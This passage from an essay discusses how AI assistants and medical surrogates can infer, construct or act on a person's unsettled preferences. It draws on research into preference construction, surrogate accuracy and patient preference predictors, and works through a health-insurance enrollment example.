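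In their procedure, a language model turns such explanations into general principles. The system then groups similar principles, summarizes each group, and keeps those that best predict the annotators' choices. Bell and colleagues add principles from people's general statements about how AI should behave, because everyday comparisons of replies rarely involve safety or fairness.

They then showed 51 people this constitution next to one that a model had inferred from choices alone, and 41 personally preferred the new one. Another 50 people rated single principles from the two constitutions and showed no significant preference for either set. Hsee's experiments found similar differences between seeing options together and seeing them alone, but in this study the first group also judged whole constitutions while the second judged single principles.

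The comparison doesn't show that the annotators' reasons made the constitution better. Half of its principles came from the general statements, and when participants explained their preferences, all 70 explanations that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness were given for preferring it. Those themes were much more common in the general statements than in the annotators' reasons. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to compare constitutions built from the same choices, with and without the reasons. Bell and colleagues describe the results as candidates that the people affected should discuss and ratify before anyone trains a model on them.

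### Adding up first reactions

Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from their mistakes. Armstrong has proposed building a utility function from many partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes about a few features of a situation while ignoring the rest. For example, Ruth might think a doctor who knows her is better than one who doesn't, without considering money.

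To collect these comparisons, an AI system would estimate how she would respond to many "one-step hypotheticals". These are prompts, such as a friend's question or a news item, that make her think about something she was not considering. They are brief so that the system learns how she reacts without changing her much. The system would then combine her reactions, taking account of how strong they are and what she thinks about her own preferences.

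Suppose it predicts her reactions to ten prompts. Six favor plan A with an average strength of 2, and four favor plan B with an average strength of 4.

| Rule for combining them | Plan A | Plan B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the reactions | 6 | 4 |
| Add up their strength | 12 | 16 |
| Add up their strength, but halve plan B's because she doesn't want fear of unlikely bills to guide her | 12 | 8 |

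Each rule is reasonable and gives a definite winner, but the winners differ. Armstrong accepts that the result is partly constructed. When a reader asked whether his prompts would reveal hidden preferences or force people to make choices, he answered that they would do a bit of both. He expects people's reactions to the prompts to conflict but thinks they still contain a lot of information.

The choice of prompts matters as much as the rule. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, so choosing which ones to ask about already requires a theory of what values are. For example, to find out whether someone values integrity, a questioner has to know to ask about promises and awkward truths.

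Armstrong wants first reactions because they give the system little chance to influence the person, while decision analysts want considered answers because first reactions leave things out. The analysts have the better case for a choice like Ruth's, because her conflicting answers were first reactions and each seems to have left out something she cares about. But a longer conversation gives an assistant more opportunity to steer her, so it needs more supervision. Few people would want the interview for small decisions, such as whether to accept substitute groceries.

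### What a wiser Ruth would want

A more ambitious proposal is to follow the preferences Ruth would have if she were better informed and had thought for longer. Philosophers call these idealized values. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* explains that they appeal even to people who doubt that there are moral facts independent of us, because a person can still be wrong about what she would value if she were perfectly wise and informed. In the early 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version for AI called coherent extrapolated volition, in which the system should do what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It includes only the wishes on which the extrapolation converges.

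Somebody has to specify how the person becomes wiser. She could read, argue with critics, or try out different ways of living, in any order. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), argues that different ways of reflecting may lead to different values, and that none is likely to have special authority. Letting an idealized Ruth choose the procedure wouldn't solve this, because we would first need a procedure to idealize her. Carlsmith also thinks that appealing to a wiser self makes people too passive. Someone who only tries to predict what that self would value overlooks the fact that she is partly deciding what kind of person to become.

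This problem gets worse if people construct their preferences. Suppose 100 copies of Ruth each think about the plans every evening for years. In the first case, she has a fixed leaning, so that on any evening there is a 60% chance that she thinks of a reason for plan A. The share of evenings on which each copy thinks of one will approach 60%, and the copies will agree.

Now suppose that she has no fixed leaning. She starts with one reason for each plan, represented by two cards in a hat. Every evening she draws a card at random and puts it back with a duplicate, so thinking of a reason makes her more likely to think of it again. Mathematicians call this model Pólya's urn. For each copy of her, the share of cards favoring plan A hardly changes after a few years, but the copies settle at different shares, spread evenly between 0% and 100%. About ten copies end up with less than 10% of their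 cards favoring plan A, and about ten with more than 90%. Roughly half the copies would choose each plan, and nearly all could truthfully say that they had thought about it for years and had a settled view.

Real reflection also turns up facts and mistakes, which can lead people to the same answer. All 100 copies would reject a plan that cost more and covered less. Reflection is therefore most likely to converge when a decision depends on facts, and least likely when it depends on a trade-off between values. An agent could act only on what all the copies agree about, as Yudkowsky's definition suggests. But like Bernheim and Rangel's rule of keeping only the preferences that hold in every frame, this would often leave close decisions unresolved.

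### Tests that a bad procedure can pass

If no procedure has special authority, we might judge procedures by the preferences they produce. The usual tests are whether a preference lasts, whether it stays the same when the question is reworded, and whether the person endorses it afterward.

Endorsement is easy to measure too soon after a choice. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) asked 28 students to rate features of a job, such as a long commute or a private office. The students then chose between one job with better pay and more vacation and another with a shorter commute and a private office. By the time they had chosen, their ratings had shifted to support the choice. A week later, the desirability ratings had returned to about where they started. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within 15 minutes.

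The importance that students gave to features on which their chosen job was worse recovered less clearly. It fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still 4.8 after a week. Simon and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which most of the shift happened before people decided, so the shift was not just an excuse they made up afterward. Working through a decision seems to bring people's reasons into agreement for a while. To find out whether Ruth endorses her choice, an assistant should wait several days before asking.

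Waiting helps, but each test has cases it can't catch.

| Test | What it can catch | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stability | Enthusiasm that fades once the decision is over | A price that began with an arbitrary number |
| Resistance to reframing | An answer that depends on one wording | A slogan that stops her from considering anything else |
| Later endorsement | A result she regrets | A change that also altered her standards |

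Using all the tests together doesn't solve the problem. After ten months of persuasive questions, most of the grocery assistant's customers gave stable answers that didn't change with the wording and that they would have approved of. Like the tests for inconsistent annotators, these tests detect bad answers more reliably than they confirm good ones.

A preference can also fail a test because the person had a good reason to change it. Someone who learns that her doctor is about to retire should change her mind about plan A. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish changes that a person would endorse on further reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. This is the right distinction, but drawing it requires a view about what counts as good reflection.

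### Who approves the procedure

A procedure that shapes what Ruth wants may also shape what she thinks of the procedure. If her approval were enough to justify it, a cult's methods would be justified whenever its members approved of them. This circularity objection applies to decision analysis and moral graphs as much as to idealized values.

One reply is to use several independent procedures. If each were equally likely to produce plan A or plan B whatever Ruth cared about, three would all agree by chance one time in four, and five would all agree one time in sixteen. Agreement is therefore some evidence that the answer reflects what Ruth cares about. This holds only if the procedures are independent. Three interviews by the same chatbot may share a bias, and Ruth may repeat in later interviews what she said in the first.

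Developers can avoid the problem of memory by randomly assigning similar people to different procedures. If 70 out of 100 people choose plan A after one procedure and 40 out of 100 after another, the procedure determined the choice for at least 30% of them. This difference doesn't show which plan Ruth should have, but it does show that her choice after either procedure may depend more on the procedure than on her.

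Ruth can also consent to the procedure in advance. Before she discusses the plans, she might agree that the assistant will take its facts from an independent source, ask in several ways, and wait a week before enrolling her. The procedure can't have produced this approval, because it hasn't started. Her consent may still depend on how someone describes the procedure, and she can't foresee everywhere it might lead. She can reduce the risk by keeping some subjects off limits. She might want help weighing her doctor against money, but not reconsidering a religious objection to certain treatments. Such limits make most sense for convictions she holds firmly, since she has more to lose there from a procedure she doesn't fully understand.

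The remaining safeguard is the freedom to reopen the question. This works well for mistakes a person notices later, but it doesn't help someone who sees no mistake, such as a contented cult member who is free to leave but doesn't want to. Somebody other than the original questioner should therefore raise the question again after a while, so that reopening it doesn't depend on the person thinking of it.

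None of these replies completely removes the circularity, because somebody still has to judge whether two procedures are independent and whether they were described fairly, and those judgments also rest on values. But people face the same problem when they check one memory against another, and they still have good reasons to trust some memories more than others. The safeguards also rule out procedures that approval alone would allow. If plan B's insurer secretly paid the assistant a commission, Ruth might end up happy with plan B, but she probably wouldn't have agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

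Reopening has a practical limit in her case, because she can't change plans for a year. At the next enrollment, the assistant should ask her what her doctor is worth to her before it shows her the range from last year.

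## Acting for a principal on questions never asked

Ruth's assistant can ask her again next year, but some agents have to act for a person they can't ask at all. Doctors have long faced this problem. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

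The usual rule in such cases is substituted judgment. The person who decides for the patient, called a surrogate, should choose what the patient would choose if she could. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this rule into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that the surrogate should decide the same way. If S had never formed a preference about tube feeding, the factual question may have no answer.

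### How well relatives guess

Researchers can't check a surrogate's decision against the wishes of someone in a coma, so they ask patients what treatment they would want in an imaginary situation and ask their surrogates to predict the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

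Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule that ignores who the patient is. It predicts that she will want life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were easier than average, and the researchers had to decide whether vague words like "unlikely" meant good or bad prospects, so the near tie may be luck. Still, one would expect people who had known the patient for years to do better.

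Partners also overestimate how much they know. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, compared what 667 Swiss adults aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. More than 80% thought they knew them rather well or very well. On average, they got 1.9 out of three questions about medical treatment right. They also rated how important 11 things, such as avoiding pain or not dying alone, were to their partner on a four-point scale. On average, they matched the partner's exact rating for 5.1 of the 11 and correctly judged whether the partner thought something important or not for 8.6. They usually knew what mattered to their partner but often didn't know how much, which is what a surrogate needs to know when two of those things conflict.

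### How steady patients are

Some of these errors may not be the relatives' fault, because patients change their answers too.

| Patients | What they answered | Period | Kept the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85 people aged 65 or over in Granada | Whether they would want treatment in six illnesses | 18 months | 86% |
| 104 people with advanced cancer | Longer life or comfort | One month | 81% |
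| The same cancer patients | Longer life or comfort | Up to three months | 68% |
| Frail older people after an acute illness | How important it is to extend life | 24 weeks | 61% |
| The same frail patients | How important it is to be comfortable | 24 weeks | 86% |

*Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* (2013) reports the Granada result, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* reports the cancer results, and *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports the results for frail patients.

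Researchers who ask more often find more change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions went with a further 7 percentage points of patients changing. Part of this is just arithmetic. Suppose a patient gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The chance that she changes her answer at least once is

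Asked twice: 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 18%

Asked seven times: 1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷ ≈ 52%

She can therefore count as unstable without changing her mind. But random wavering probably doesn't explain all of the instability. In one of the studies, patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift toward quality of life and away from living longer. In another, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift toward aggressive treatment. A surrogate trying to work out what a patient would have wanted has to decide what mood to imagine her in and what to imagine she knows.

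Other patients have no answer yet. *Patient participation in palliative care decisions* reports that most patients in the observed consultations arrived without a preference about their treatment and had not expected to face the decision. The doctors suggested options, asked what the patients thought, and worked out a preference with them. *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity* reports that between 12% and 42% of older patients with several illnesses had no preference, or none yet, about specific life-sustaining treatments, because nobody had discussed the alternatives with them.

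In *What the patient would have decided*, Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) argue that substituted judgment often gives surrogates little or no guidance. A surrogate has to imagine the patient as competent, but the rule doesn't specify how competent, or in what circumstances the patient decides. S might have said yes if asked whether to go on feeding her, and no if asked whether to keep her alive in this state. Phillips and Wendler (2014) describe a related dispute about whether surrogates should try to make the decision the patient would have made if competent.

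### A language model trained on one patient

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. They wanted to survey many people about imaginary medical decisions and use the results to predict a patient's preference from facts such as her age, education and religion. Critics objected that this would not respect the patient as an individual, because what most people like her want may have nothing to do with her own values.

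Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalized version called the P4, a language model with extra training on one person's writing and records, such as emails, medical files, and answers to questionnaires. A survey might suggest that most young women like S would refuse tube feeding, while a P4 trained on her writing might predict that she would want it. Earp and colleagues also want the P4 to predict how she would like others to make the decision, and how certain she would be.

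By April 2026 they had not finished a prototype, but other researchers have built something similar. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes predictors trained on survey data from 1,811 Swiss adults. The best predicted whether someone would want resuscitation with 70.6% accuracy, and the predictors did better than people's partners. But in Meier's smaller sample from the same survey, 63% wanted resuscitation. If the share was similar among the 1,811, always predicting yes would have come within about eight percentage points of the best predictor.

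*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate when it predicted patients' choices between treatments from a sample of their earlier choices. GPT-4 did better when the treatments differed more noticeably, which is also when people are most likely to have a preference already. Neither system chose a treatment for anybody, so these experiments don't show whether patients would accept a system's choice as their own. Peng and colleagues' studies give another reason for caution, because digital twins' answers to unfamiliar questions correlated only weakly, at about 0.20, with those of the people they modeled.

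*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if S left relevant evidence about her wishes, her family could use it without a P4, and if she didn't, a P4 would have nothing to go on. The first claim underestimates how hard it is to find the evidence. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), the P4 points to an old email in which a man called John, writing about a friend's father who could no longer communicate after a stroke, said that he would never want to be kept alive like that. John's family might never have found the email. The second claim is harder to answer, because a P4 would still produce a prediction for someone who had left no relevant evidence, and that prediction might sound just as confident.

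Earp and colleagues accept that nobody can know what an incapacitated patient would have wanted if no record settles it. Even a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before. They argue that every method has this problem, so we should compare the P4 with human surrogates and use whichever does better. Researchers could test both on healthy people's answers to imaginary cases, or on people who are about to lose capacity.

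This is a good reply to someone who doubts that we can find out what S wanted, but it doesn't help if she had no preference to find. As with digital twins, researchers would learn more by putting each question to a P4 in several wordings. Suppose S's P4 gives a 90% chance that she would agree to "go on being fed" and a 20% chance that she would agree to "be kept alive in this state". Her family should be told that she probably had no settled view, and not just given the 55% average, which would hide this.

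The medical ethicists Georg Starke and Ralf Jox also objected that a P4 wouldn't understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that a family can respect a grandfather's wish to refuse treatment if he has less than a 25% chance of recovering his faculties, without knowing his reasons. That is true of a wish he already has, but if he has never formed one, his family has only his reasons to work with. A P4 may then be more useful for finding those reasons than for predicting whether he would accept treatment.

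### What else an agent could be faithful to

A surrogate who tries to give the patient's own answer acts as a delegate. This protects people with unusual wishes, such as someone who wants tube feeding when most people in her position would refuse it. But when the principal's answer depends on the question, as Ruth's does, even a perfect delegate would just repeat her reversal.

A trustee instead uses its own judgment about what is good for the principal. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a member of Parliament owed them his judgment as well as his hard work. Doctors call the corresponding rule for patients the best-interests standard, and many relatives who decide for a patient seem to prefer it. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being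 than on her preferences. The main argument for a trustee is that people can have an interest in something they have never thought about. A clause on page 40 of an insurance contract can be bad for Ruth even if she has no opinion of it.

However, a trustee may override a conviction it doesn't share. A doctor who thinks only of survival might give blood to an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who carries a card refusing it. Trustees can avoid this by counting a person's convictions among her interests, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* also treats a patient's preferences as central to their best interests. But then the trustee needs to know how much each concern matters to the person, and Ruth has never decided how much her doctor matters to her.

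Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow norms that fit their role, negotiated by the people the systems affect. A system with a narrow job would follow the standards for that job, and a general assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant. People can agree on such norms before anyone knows what a particular user wants, and can check whether a system follows them. For example, a good benefits adviser tells clients about any commission and meets their deadlines, even if the clients have never thought about either.

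But the accepted norms of a role can be bad. Many doctors in the mid-twentieth century thought it right to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. Requiring everyone's agreement would help here, since patients had little say in that custom. It would help less with Ruth's choice, because people could agree on everything a good adviser should do and still not know whether she should keep her doctor or save money.

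An agent could also do only what its principal has authorized. In agency law, an agent that exceeds its authority generally needs the principal to ratify the act afterward with knowledge of the relevant facts. This rule suits an AI assistant, because Ruth can authorize it to handle something without having a view on every detail, and it can't treat a good guess about her wishes as permission. The rule works badly in an emergency, when an unconscious patient may have authorized nobody. Ratification is also weak evidence that the agent chose well if acting can change what the principal wants. People in choice blindness experiments defended choices they had never made, so Ruth might approve of plan B just because she finds herself enrolled in it. If she would have approved of plan A as readily, her approval doesn't show that the assistant picked the right plan.

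Finally, an agent can keep the options open until the principal decides. This leaves her to form the preference herself, and resembles Sugden's idea of judging arrangements by the opportunities they give people. Waiting makes sense for a patient who may recover. Shalowitz and colleagues report that many Americans would want life-saving treatment for even a 1% chance of a state of health they could accept. But they also cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 adults would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. If S felt the same way about her condition, feeding her while everyone waits would give her what she wanted to avoid.

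### Faithfulness to an intent that isn't there yet

OpenAI's Model Spec, which is founded on faithfulness to human intent, combines several of these ideas. Under the October 2026 revision, models should serve what people value, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. They should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. Following instructions resembles staying within one's authority, while serving what people value could be a job for a delegate or a trustee. The limits are closer to the norms of a role. Before the revision, OpenAI also wrote in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intended to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its site that doesn't benefit them.

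Ruth clearly meant to have health insurance by the deadline, but she hadn't settled how much she would pay to keep her doctor. An assistant faithful to her intent should therefore make sure she is insured, but it can't claim the same authority for its choice of plan. The commitment about revenue rules out choosing the plan that earns OpenAI more, but "users' benefit" doesn't determine which plan to choose until someone decides how to weigh keeping her doctor against her bills.

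OpenAI's reason for the revision is that more capable models need judgment when their instructions don't cover a case. That is sensible, but an assistant could use its judgment to predict Ruth's answer, to promote her interests, or to stop and ask her, and these might lead to different plans. An assistant with years of her messages may also easily treat its inferences about her as instructions from her. It could guard against this by telling her which of its actions followed her instructions and which filled gaps in them.

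### Ruth's plan, with and without time to ask

Suppose the assistant notices the conflict between Ruth's two original answers a week before the deadline. On any of these views of its job, it should tell her that she chose plan A but put a higher price on plan B, and ask again. No single wording is neutral, so it should ask in more than one way to avoid favoring either plan. A delegate then doesn't have to guess her answer, and a trustee can learn what her doctor means to her. A good adviser wouldn't hide a conflict that affects the advice, and an agent unsure of its authority can ask for it. Both plans also stay open while she thinks.

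Now suppose the assistant has asked her, in the three ways described earlier, what her doctor is worth to her. Two of her answers favor plan A and the third favors plan B. Before the assistant can show her the conflict, she boards a long flight, and the deadline will pass before she lands. If the assistant does nothing, she will get the monthly cash payment and have no insurance.

| What the assistant tries to do | What it does | What could change this |
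| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the answer she would give | Picks plan A, because the enrollment form shows the plans side by side | A form that asked for prices |
| Serve her interests | Picks plan A, because a mistake would cost her less | Counting only money, which favors plan B |
| Follow the norms of its role | Does what advisers have agreed to do for clients they can't reach, such as renewing last year's plan | A different agreement |
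| Stay within its authority | Picks either plan and asks her to ratify it | Reading her instruction narrowly, which leaves her uninsured |
| Keep her options open | Picks plan A if her doctor might not take her back later | A right to switch out of plan B midyear |

Plan B saves Ruth $90 a month, but avoiding its paperwork is worth $30 to her, so plan A would cost her only $60 a month even if her doctor were worth nothing to her. If the highest of her three answers was right, plan B would cost her $120 a month. Over a year, she could lose $720 with plan A or $1,440 with plan B. Another low answer about her doctor couldn't reverse this comparison. A trustee who cares more about the most likely loss than the largest one might still choose plan B, but would first have to decide which of her answers was most likely to be right.

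The assistant should enroll Ruth in plan A. Leaving her uninsured would go against the one thing she clearly intended, and plan A is what she picked when she saw the plans together. It would also do her less harm if it turned out to be the wrong choice. The assistant should record that it chose for her and why, not that she prefers plan A. Otherwise the assistant, or a digital twin trained on its records, may later treat that choice as evidence of what she wants. It should also tell her when she lands, in case her employer still allows a correction.

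The assistant could have avoided most of this by asking Ruth weeks earlier what to do if it couldn't reach her. She may have a view about that even if she has none about the plans. Such views also depend on what people know. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. Before Ruth tells the assistant to guess what she would say, it should tell her how often such guesses are wrong.
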